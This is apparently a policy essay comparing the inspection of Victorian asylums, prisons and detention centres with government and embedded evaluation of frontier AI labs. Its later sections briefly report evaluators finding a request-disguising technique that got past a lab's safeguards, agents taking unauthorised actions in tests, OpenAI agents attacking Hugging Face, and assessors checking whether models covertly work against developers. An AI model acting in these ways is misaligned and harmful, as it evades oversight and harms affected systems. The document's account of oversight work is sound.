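In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute's tests were meant to give governments evidence to "decide if, when and how to intervene". They wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates", that AISI never endorsed a model as safe, and that the companies were ultimately responsible for safety.

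Because AISI refuses to certify models, it can report a fault without criticising its own decision, unlike the Metropolitan Commissioners. But it also has no approval to withhold, and the British government cannot stop a release on its behalf. Ilott and Leung mentioned a government plan to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they thought a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later, AISI still had no statutory footing.

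Evaluators therefore have to persuade the lab to act on a finding, and in some documented cases they have. OpenAI described several in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published in September 2025. The American centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have exploited them to control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws within one business day. AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its product or retrained its classifiers in response to some of these reports.

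Anthropic published a similar account the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The government testers had found, among other things, a way of disguising harmful requests that worked across many subjects. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards, because patching only that trick would have left related ones working.

The companies wrote both accounts and had an interest in looking responsive, but the details are specific enough to be credible. The improvements resemble those that the Commissioners got from well-disposed asylum owners. The companies also had their own reasons to make these repairs. A flaw that lets strangers take over a customer's computer is bad for business, and a lab can usually fix it without giving up a launch. Neither account describes a lab that delayed or cancelled a release because of what a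 government evaluator found. That would be a harder test of AISI's influence, closer to what the Commissioners faced at Belle Vue House.

### How much AISI publishes

AISI publishes research, its testing software and some results. It also released dozens of its tests, so an outside researcher can repeat part of its work on any model on sale. Ilott and Leung explain that it cannot release everything, because results often contain sensitive material. This is reasonable up to a point, since a full description of how to get a model to help with a pathogen would be dangerous, at least until the lab had fixed the weakness.

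But AISI could often say it had found a serious fault without explaining how to exploit it. The Commissioners in Lunacy published far more about individual institutions. Their annual report for 1879 reproduced their reports on every institution they had visited and listed every asylum with its superintendent or proprietor. The British government, by contrast, will not give a running list of the models AISI has been able to test. The public often learns AISI's results from safety documents that the labs write, and a lab can leave some results out even if it summarises the others accurately.

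AISI has published unwelcome findings about named companies. Its account of the tests in July 2026 identified the models whose agents had taken unauthorised actions. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI publishes its worst findings or only those that a lab is prepared to see made public.

### CAISSI's leaders and its silence

The American centre used to publish reports on particular models. In September 2025, as CAISI, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. The news came on 10 June, about a week after the executive order that set up a voluntary preview of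 new models with a classified threshold. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

In October, the AI data company Scale did publish one project, a benchmark called DualChem that is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Publishing one helps other people test models, but it doesn't show what the centre concluded about any model it tested itself.

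The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the centre's acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent leader. A temporary head who also runs another agency has less time to defend an awkward finding, and probably less standing to do it.

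The White House was meanwhile gaining control of the centre. In October Reuters summarised a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

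The Associated Press was more cautious about how formal this was. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

At Devizes the Commissioners knew whose refusal they were reporting, but under an informal arrangement it is hard to know who is responsible when nobody acts on a finding. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, its acting head runs NIST, and two White House officials reportedly share its management. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

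### The undisclosed framework

The June order required officials to work out how the government would test new models. On 3 August, a White House official said they had finished designing voluntary cybersecurity tests of how well the most advanced American models could hack. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

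The government classified the benchmarks and thresholds. It left the framework itself unclassified but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The companies due for testing therefore knew more about the rules than Congress or the public could learn from what the government had released.

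Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the White House still had not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished by how quickly the government responded but thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

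The two sides also reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the letter of refusal, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Cairncross. The office had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September not to share new models with AISI until American testers had finished testing them. One White House office therefore had a say in who tested the models, what the public could read about the tests and, if the reported plan went ahead, the work of the centre's senior staff.

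Evaluators have good reason to keep their test questions secret. A lab that knew them could train its model to pass, and questions about hacking or weapons could help an attacker. But these reasons don't justify secrecy about who sees the results, what counts as failure in general terms, or what officials do after a model fails. The Commissioners in Lunacy wanted the timing of their visits kept secret, but anyone could read the Act that set out what they had to inspect and what action they could take.

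### Telling capture from political control

A government evaluator can keep quiet about a fault because the lab has won it over or because a minister has told it to. A captured evaluator protects the lab, but one under political control does whatever the government wants at the time, which may help or hurt the lab. For example, the administration that asked AI companies to police themselves in September 2026 had used export controls against one of them in June.

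Closeness to ministers can even make an inspector stricter. In the Commission's early years, the Home Secretary got the Commissioners to apply one section of the 1845 Act more rigidly than they wanted, so they drew up general rules for county asylums. They also needed a Home Secretary's support to win the dispute over Hanwell. This history gives some support to the view that CAISSI could gain from being nearer the president. A lab would find it harder to ignore a recommendation from the White House than one from a small centre in a standards agency.

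But the help lasts only while the minister agrees with the finding. If the White House wants American companies to release models quickly, it can use the same connection to suppress a result that might slow them down. The companies would benefit just as if they had captured the centre, but without influencing its staff.

The events of 2026 fit political control better than capture. The administration reportedly ordered the end of the reports, the leadership turnover happened inside the government, and officials refused to release the documents. There is less evidence that the labs were behind any of this. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which may mean that the company valued the tests or that it did not fear them. But three labs reviewed the draft framework, and outsiders cannot tell whether they asked for changes or got any.

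Published results would help outsiders tell capture from political control. If a centre was gentle with every lab it relied on for access, they could suspect capture. If its findings were harsh on foreign models, or on a company that had quarrelled with the White House, but mild on the rest, political control would be the better guess. The DeepSeek report of 2025 suited the administration's policy towards China, but its findings may also have been correct. Because the report was public, researchers could examine and debate its methods.

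Without publication, outsiders can't make such comparisons or rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a staff shortage or models that passed every test. Allegations of corruption are as hard to disprove as to prove, so secrecy also harms an honest evaluator, which can't show that it is honest. Parliament at least had the Commissioners' annual reports, even if they misled it about Quail, whereas for the American framework the public had 132 pages and anonymous accounts.

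## Did later reforms of custodial inspection work?

Parliament replaced the Commissioners in Lunacy in 1914 and later abolished their successor, the Board of Control. Since then, legislators have given inspectors of prisons, psychiatric hospitals and detention centres much of what the Commissioners lacked, including the power to choose whom they interview and protection for people who talk to them. The results are relevant to anyone who wants similar powers for AI evaluators. Inspectors who use these powers well find more faults, but staff at several British institutions still hid serious abuse from inspectors until somebody brought in a hidden camera.

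### The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture

The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) sets up regular visits to places of detention. It came into force in 2006, and more than ninety countries have joined it, though the United States has not. An international Subcommittee on Prevention, with up to 25 members, visits these countries in turn. Each country must also maintain at least one independent visiting body, called a national preventive mechanism. These national bodies have to do most of the visiting, because 25 people can't regularly inspect the prisons of more than ninety countries.

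The treaty covers any public or private place that an official order prevents someone from leaving. A definition this broad might have spared the Commissioners their dispute with Guy's Hospital. The treaty also deals with several other difficulties the Commissioners had:

- Inspectors can see all information about how many detainees there are, where the authorities hold them and how staff treat them.
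- They choose which places to visit and whom to interview, without witnesses. They can also interview anyone else who may know something, such as an employee.
- A government can object to a visit by the Subcommittee only for urgent reasons that temporarily prevent it, such as serious disorder in the prison. A declared state of emergency is not enough.
- No official may punish anyone for giving inspectors information, "whether true or false".

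If the protection covered only true statements, a prison could punish a complainant first and argue about the truth later. Patients who feared the kind of revenge John Perceval described to MPs had good reason to say nothing.

The treaty is weaker on what happens after a visit. A government must examine and discuss the inspectors' recommendations, but it need not carry them out. The Subcommittee's reports stay confidential unless the government requests publication or publishes part of a report itself. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the Subcommittee's parent body, the Committee against Torture, can vote to publish the report. Governments might not have agreed to open their prisons on stricter terms. But a government that accepts every recommendation and acts slowly can keep a bad report private for a long time.

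The treaty does not guarantee surprise visits either, since the Subcommittee has to notify governments of its programme so that they can make practical arrangements. It also allows inspectors to have worked in the institutions they visit. It lists prison and police administration among the suitable backgrounds for Subcommittee members, which allows the same mixture of knowledge and sympathy that the Lunacy Commission got from former superintendents.

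In 2009 Britain named a group of existing inspectorates as its national preventive mechanism. They included the prisons inspectorate for England and Wales and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England.

### Unannounced visits and surveys in British prisons

The prisons inspectorate took its present form in the early 1980s, when Parliament gave the chief inspector a statutory post outside the prison service. Most of its inspections are unannounced, and it publishes its reports. Inspectors carry keys, so they can walk around without an escort.

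The inspectorate also surveys a random sample of prisoners in confidence and compares their answers with those from similar prisons. This partly solves the problem Commissioner Campbell faced when he had only a patient's word against a nurse's. Suppose that two-fifths of the prisoners in one prison say that staff have threatened them, compared with a fifth in similar prisons. Some may be lying or mistaken, but to dismiss the complaints, inspectors would have to explain why so many more prisoners were lying or mistaken there than elsewhere. A survey is much less useful when staff abuse only a few people, because the average hardly changes, and some victims may be unable to fill in a form.

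The inspectorate can't force a prison to improve. When it returned to Liverpool prison in 2017, it found that managers had fully carried out only 22 of the 89 recommendations from its previous inspection. Later that year the government agreed to an "urgent notification" procedure, in which the chief inspector writes publicly to the Justice Secretary about a prison in serious trouble and the minister must reply publicly within 28 days. This stops a minister from leaving a letter unanswered, as the magistrates' chairman in Wiltshire did in 1850, but not from giving a poor answer.

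The inspectorate used these methods at Brook House, an immigration detention centre at Gatwick Airport, on an unannounced visit in late 2016, and wrote a broadly favourable report. The next year Callum Tulley, a custody officer there, secretly filmed his colleagues for the BBC programme *Panorama*. The public inquiry that followed reported in 2023 credible evidence of 19 incidents, within five months of 2017, that could amount to inhuman or degrading treatment. Conditions may have got worse after the inspection, but the inspectorate evidently doubted its own methods, because it began to offer confidential interviews to detainees and staff.

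### American advocates with a right of entry

The United States gives some inspection powers to organisations that represent the inmates. Congress created protection and advocacy agencies in 1975, after journalists exposed conditions at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities. In 1986 it extended the system to people with mental illness. Every state has an agency, which must be independent of care providers.

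The agencies' staff can enter an institution, visit residents' living areas unaccompanied and speak to residents in private. They can also see records, including the institution's own reports on injuries and deaths. Under the law on developmental disabilities, an institution has three working days to supply records that an agency is entitled to see. If a resident has died, or there is good reason to think someone is in serious and immediate danger, the institution has 24 hours and the agency needs nobody's consent.

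The Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society had no such rights in the 1850s. The American agencies can also sue. When Virginia's state hospitals withheld records about two deaths and an injury, the state's agency sued state officials in federal court, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could bring the case.

An agency that represents residents has less reason than a government inspectorate to stay on good terms with managers. It isn't neutral, though, and its clients' wishes may conflict with one another or with other people's safety. We know little about how much abuse these agencies prevent, because they can count the complaints they settle and the lawsuits they win but not the abuse that would have happened without them.

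### Winterbourne View

Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities and autism, most of whom were held there under the Mental Health Act. It had 24 beds and charged an average of £3,500 a week per patient. In May 2011 *Panorama* broadcast footage of staff tormenting and assaulting patients, which an undercover reporter had filmed during five weeks as a support worker there.

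A senior nurse, Terry Bryan, had tried to stop the abuse seven months earlier. Press Gazette reports that on 11 October 2010 he sent the hospital's acting manager an email listing 18 concerns. *Winterbourne View Hospital* (Flynn, 2012), the official review of the case, found that the email reached the council's team for protecting vulnerable adults, which forwarded it to the CQC and believed that the acting manager was dealing with it. The CQC did not contact Bryan because it assumed that the council or Castlebeck, the company that owned the hospital, was doing so. Bryan eventually went to the BBC.

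Several public bodies also had evidence that could have shown a pattern if anyone had combined it. Between January 2008 and May 2011 the council received 40 alerts about possible harm to patients at the hospital, and the police had 29 contacts with it. Patients went to hospital emergency departments 78 times, mostly because of seizures, injuries and self-harm. The council handled each alert as a separate case, and emergency doctors had no system that showed them a patient's earlier visits. A single injury might have been an accident, but the combined records would have been much harder to dismiss.

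According to Flynn, staff and officials put patients' complaints down to mental incapacity, mental illness or a wish to leave, reasons that would have been familiar in Victorian asylums. A patient she calls Tom told his family about abuse that he had suffered and seen. When they complained, the manager replied that Tom would say "anything" to get home. The police heard of nine incidents in which staff had allegedly harmed patients. Only one led to a successful prosecution, and another member of staff had witnessed that assault.

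The CQC had a right to enter Winterbourne View and to interview detained patients in private, so a lack of legal access can't explain the failure. The hospital did make it harder for other people to see inside, by no longer letting relatives onto the wards and by controlling patients' access to advocates. Its written policies were impressive, and inspectors who concentrated on compliance with standards did not discover what staff were doing. Flynn concluded that "light-touch regulation did not work". She wanted inspectors to treat such hospitals as high-risk and to make frequent, thorough and unannounced visits.

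The Care Quality Commission (CQC) accepted that it had failed. Its *CQC publishes report of investigation into concerns raised by Winterbourne View* (2012) describes a new team to follow up every report from a whistleblower, 250 more inspectors, and unannounced inspections of 150 services for people with learning disabilities. Former service users and family carers joined the inspection teams. Reports from whistleblowers rose from about 50 a month to more than 500, although publicity about the case probably accounts for some of the increase. The 150 inspections raised serious concerns but found no evidence of abuse on the scale of Winterbourne View. This was somewhat reassuring, but even an unannounced visit can miss abuse.

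### Whorlton Hall

In May 2019 *Panorama* showed staff taunting, threatening and restraining patients at Whorlton Hall, a private hospital in County Durham for people with severe learning disabilities and autism. Nine staff faced charges, and a jury convicted four of them of ill-treatment in 2023, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Four support workers found guilty of ill-treating people with learning disabilities*.

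Paul Lelliott, the CQC's deputy chief inspector of hospitals, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "dozens and dozens" of outsiders, including CQC staff, had visited in the 18 months before the broadcast and that none had detected the abuse (*Detention of children and young people with learning disabilities and/or autism*, 2019). The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients* reports that CQC staff were there less than a month before the broadcast and raised no concerns, though the CQC stressed that this was not an inspector-led inspection.

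The most damaging discovery was that the CQC had written a critical report in 2015 and never published it. Barry Stanley-Wilkinson had led that year's inspection with a team that included a psychiatrist, a clinical psychologist and a nurse. According to the committee's chair, Harriet Harman, his draft recorded that patients accused staff of bullying and did not know how to protect themselves. In one patient's records, the first step listed for handling an allegation against staff was to ignore it. The draft rated the hospital "requires improvement", the second-lowest of four ratings, on all five of the CQC's questions.

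When the report did not appear, Stanley-Wilkinson complained. The CQC's internal investigator agreed that it should be published, and the draft of his findings reached Lelliott on 2 March 2016. A new team began inspecting Whorlton Hall the next day. The CQC's *Whorlton Hall Quality Report* (2016) rated the hospital "good" overall.

Lelliott denied Harman's suggestion that the CQC had suppressed a diligent report and replaced it with a "whitewash". The draft also recorded patients saying that staff treated them with respect, and a quality panel had doubted whether the evidence fitted together. The earliest draft the CQC could find dated from 16 weeks after the visit, which Lelliott thought a strange delay if the inspectors suspected abuse. He also said the 2016 report mentioned the 2015 findings 17 times.

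The Care Quality Commission (CQC) commissioned an independent review by David Noble, which partly supported each side. According to the CQC's summary, Noble found that the decision not to publish was wrong, but found no evidence that staff were abusing patients in 2015. The BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse* reports that Stanley-Wilkinson called the decision a "missed opportunity" to prevent abuse. Her claim is plausible but hard to prove. Ian Trenholm, the CQC's chief executive, told the committee that the public bodies that pay for care keep sending patients to hospitals rated "requires improvement" and usually stop only at "inadequate". The rating alone might therefore have changed little. But if the report had been published, families and later inspectors could have read the allegations of bullying and asked what had been done about them.

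Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, reviewed how the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulated Whorlton Hall hospital from 2015 to 2019. She found that the CQC had followed its own procedures, according to its *CQC publishes independent review into its regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2020). At Winterbourne View the CQC had failed to follow up a specific warning, whereas at Whorlton Hall its staff visited repeatedly but followed procedures that were not good enough.

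### Two ways of inspecting the same detention centres

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people it may deport in more than 200 facilities, and in 2016 two teams inspected some of the same ones. *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, compared the two teams. One came from Nakamoto, a private company working for the branch of ICE that runs detention. The other came from the Office of Detention Oversight, a part of ICE separate from that branch.

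| | Nakamoto | Office of Detention Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities inspected a year | About 100 | About 30 |
| Usual team | 3 to 5 people for 3 days | 6 or 7 people for 3 days |
| Standards checked | 39 to 42 | 15 or 16 |
| Interviews | 85 to 100 detainees, mostly in groups with guards present | 10 to 40 detainees, one at a time and in private |
| Faults found at the same 29 facilities | 209 | 475 |

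The Office of Detention Oversight found more than twice as many faults as the other team while checking fewer than half as many standards, or about six times as many faults per standard. Part of the gap may be because the Office concentrated on the standards that mattered most for health, safety and rights, which facilities may have broken more often, and because the two teams came at different times. But the inspector general's staff watched both teams at work, and based on what they saw, the most likely explanation is that the Office was more thorough.

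Some Nakamoto inspectors accepted brief answers from staff without looking at the records. They asked detainees whether they spoke English before choosing whom to interview, and a guard once translated. At one facility, a Nakamoto inspector recorded on the second day of the inspection that the inspector general's toll-free complaints line worked, but nobody there could dial any toll-free number until the third day. ICE employees said that these inspections were "very, very, very difficult to fail".

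The Office's inspectors collected contracts, complaints and reports of deaths before they arrived, so they could spend their time on site checking what actually happened. They interviewed everyone in segregation and used telephone interpreters. The inspector general thought some faults might have gone undetected without these interviews. But the comparison can't show how much the interviews contributed, because the Office's team also had more people, fewer standards to check and better preparation.

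DHS OIG observed only two inspections by each team, at facilities it chose by judgement rather than at random. Its descriptions of the inspectors' habits are therefore less reliable than the count of faults from 29 facilities.

Better detection of faults did not reliably get them fixed. After the Office's inspections in the 2016 fiscal year, ICE's local field offices responded to only 12 of the 25 plans for correcting faults. One facility that broke the rule on letting detainees help each other with legal papers replied that it "chooses not to change its policy". ICE also granted waivers that let facilities ignore a standard after inspectors had found them breaking it. The Office usually returned only after about three years, so a fault could last that long without being rechecked.

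ICE also had 35 monitors who worked inside 54 of the facilities. In the 2017 fiscal year they recorded 6,216 faults and resolved 4,331 of them, or about 70 percent. They could correct many small problems on the spot. For the rest, they could only recommend changes, as a Lunacy Commissioner could at a workhouse, and they depended on the field offices, some of which saw the monitors as a nuisance.

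### Does Torture Prevention Work?

Inspectors can find more faults without making detention safer. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tried to measure inspection's effect on torture itself in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), which covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), a Geneva organisation that campaigned for the Optional Protocol, commissioned the study.

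Carver and Handley first needed a measure of torture. Carver explained on the blog International Law Observer that they rejected the existing indices because these showed too many changes that had not happened. They built their own score from annual human rights reports, which they checked against other documents and interviews. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, describes the score as combining torture's frequency, spread within the country and severity.

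They then scored each country's preventive measures in four groups:

- safeguards in detention, such as telling the family and letting the detainee see a lawyer;
- the investigation and prosecution of torturers;
- monitoring, which includes visits by independent bodies;
- procedures for complaints.

They scored law and practice separately and checked how each correlated with the torture score. What police and jailers did mattered much more than what the law required. Detention safeguards had the strongest link with less torture, followed by prosecution and then monitoring. Complaints procedures had no measurable effect. Carver wrote on the International Law Observer that it would be better for training to teach professional skills, such as how to build a criminal case without a confession.

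Detention safeguards were probably more effective than monitoring because torture often happens in the first hours after an arrest, when a visiting inspector is unlikely to be there. A rule that every detainee sees a lawyer on the first day applies to every arrest, including those no inspector hears about. The magistrate's order required by the Lunacy Act of 1890 was a similar safeguard.

The study's low ranking of monitoring should be read with caution, however. According to APT, only two of the 16 countries had a working national preventive mechanism at any point in the period, so the study could not test the Optional Protocol. Petersen points out that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the preventive measures affect one another. Inspectors may check whether police actually call lawyers, for example, and some of the benefit of monitoring would then appear in the figures as a benefit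 of detention safeguards.

Correlation also can't fully separate the effects of these measures from those of a government's general wish to end torture. APT's *Does torture prevention work?* says that torture declined in all 16 countries. A new government that wanted to stop torture might improve detention, prosecute offenders and admit inspectors in the same few years. Petersen also notes that the score left out ill-treatment that fell short of torture, which would probably exclude much of what happened at Winterbourne View. Still, the result is unlikely to simply reflect what the sponsor wanted, because APT had spent years arguing for inspection visits and the study it published ranked them third.

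### Other studies of whether inspection changes outcomes

The strongest studies of inspection come from outside custody. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared California workplaces that the safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect with similar workplaces it had not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries. Random selection makes it likely that the inspections caused the difference. But the regulator could fine employers, and workers' injuries usually lead to insurance claims, while a detainee's injuries may leave no record.

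Evidence from health care is thinner. Flodgren and colleagues (2016) searched for controlled studies of whether external inspection improves care and found only two, too few to settle the question. Controlled studies of prisons and secure hospitals are even harder to do. Researchers would need to count abuse without relying on the inspectors, because a better inspection finds more abuse and can make an institution look as if it is getting worse.

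### Access, surprise, private testimony and publication

The case for a legal right of access is strong, although nobody has tested it in an experiment. Inspectors have to get in to see the ward, and the American advocates needed a court to get records that a state did not want to give them. But the CQC had this right at both British hospitals. The evidence from Winterbourne View supports also giving inspectors access to the police, council and medical records that outsiders hold about an institution, and enough staff to compare them. The institution can't edit those records, though it influences some of what goes into them.

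The evidence on unannounced inspections is mixed. All the ICE inspections that DHS OIG compared were announced, and ICE field staff said that managers could change their practices just long enough to pass. The inspector general's own team had therefore made unannounced visits to the five facilities covered by DHS OIG's *Concerns about ICE Detainee Treatment and Care at Detention Facilities* (2017). Glynis Murphy concluded that more unannounced visits might have exposed Whorlton Hall sooner, according to HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker*. She also wanted more visits in the evenings and at weekends. But when Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections, the unannounced ones did not find more problems.

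The Danish trial covered ordinary hospitals and general quality standards, and the notice given was too short for staff to fix many of the failings. Surprise should matter more for things that staff can change in an hour, such as how they speak to a patient. But staff must not be able to predict the visit. Victorian asylums relied on an attendant at the railway station to warn them that inspectors were coming. American nursing homes have annual inspections that are officially unannounced, but Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found from payroll records that staffing rose around the time of the inspection and fell afterwards, probably because inspectors came at fairly regular intervals and homes could guess when to expect them.

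The evidence for private interviews is good but incomplete. They were one of the clearest differences between the two ICE teams, and the better team spoke to far fewer people. But people may not speak candidly even in private. The Teesdale Mercury reported that patients at Whorlton Hall told CQC inspectors in March 2018 that they felt safe. They may have been telling the truth about their own treatment, or they may have been afraid or unable to explain what was wrong in a short conversation with a stranger.

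Glynis Murphy's review suggested cameras, longer interviews with patients and their families, and interviews with short-term staff who had since left, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy*. Former staff are a particularly promising source because they have seen the night shifts and no longer depend on the manager for their job. The decisive witness at both Winterbourne View and Brook House was an employee, so an inspectorate that interviews only inmates misses some of the people most able to help it.

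The best evidence that publishing inspection findings improves compliance comes from workplaces. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases that the American workplace safety regulator issued when an employer's penalty passed a set threshold. He compared workplaces near employers whose penalties were just above the threshold with workplaces near those just below it. A single press release improved compliance among nearby workplaces in the same industry by about as much as 210 inspections would have. Those employers could imagine similar publicity about themselves and had reputations to protect. A prison has no customers to lose, so the effect there may be smaller.

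Publishing a favourable verdict can do harm. In March 2018 inspectors found that staff at Whorlton Hall sometimes worked 24-hour shifts and that the hospital was breaking two regulations. The CQC did not revise ratings after a partial inspection, so the hospital kept its "good" rating from the previous September and still had it when *Panorama* broadcast its film 14 months after the inspection. Harman told Lelliott that such a rating was worse than none, because it shielded the abusers. Lelliott called this "a very valid point", and the CQC has since changed the rule. Publishing the specific faults, with the date inspectors saw them, would have been safer than leaving an old overall grade in place.

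## Which safeguards from custodial inspection would work for AI labs?

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outside evaluators have worked inside AI labs, much as ICE's monitors work inside detention centres. The labs promised these embedded assessors access close to an employee's. Because the labs let them in voluntarily, the assessors' terms show which safeguards labs will accept without a law and which would require one.

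### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team of six researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*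 (2026), quotes these terms.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR staff had already been working at Anthropic for two months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure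 nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than it described in October. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing that evidence.

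The access still exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that outsiders could not have found. The public report, from August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

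The Commissioners' misleading account of Quail stood until a historian compared it with their internal papers more than a century later. METR made the same kind of comparison in under three months because Anthropic let it read both versions.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

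| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
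| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Goodfire's role is the least like an inspector's, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

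In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

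### A legal right of access

A law could entitle a public evaluator to test any model that a lab uses or plans to release, including versions without safeguards, and to read the records of the model's training and monitoring. Such a law would have given AISI a legal claim in September 2026, when it lost access to new American models. A legal right would also settle smaller disputes. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can publish what it was refused.

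The right would have to cover unreleased models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external testing itself and would benefit if labs had to admit more assessors, but the timing of the incident supports its argument. A right to test only finished models would leave a gap like the one workhouses left in the survey of 1844.

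Such a right would take up lab engineers' time, and every additional person with access is a security risk. It might also make labs less helpful, but Parliament could reduce that danger by setting a legal minimum and leaving evaluators free to negotiate for more. The Commissioners in Lunacy worked this way for decades.

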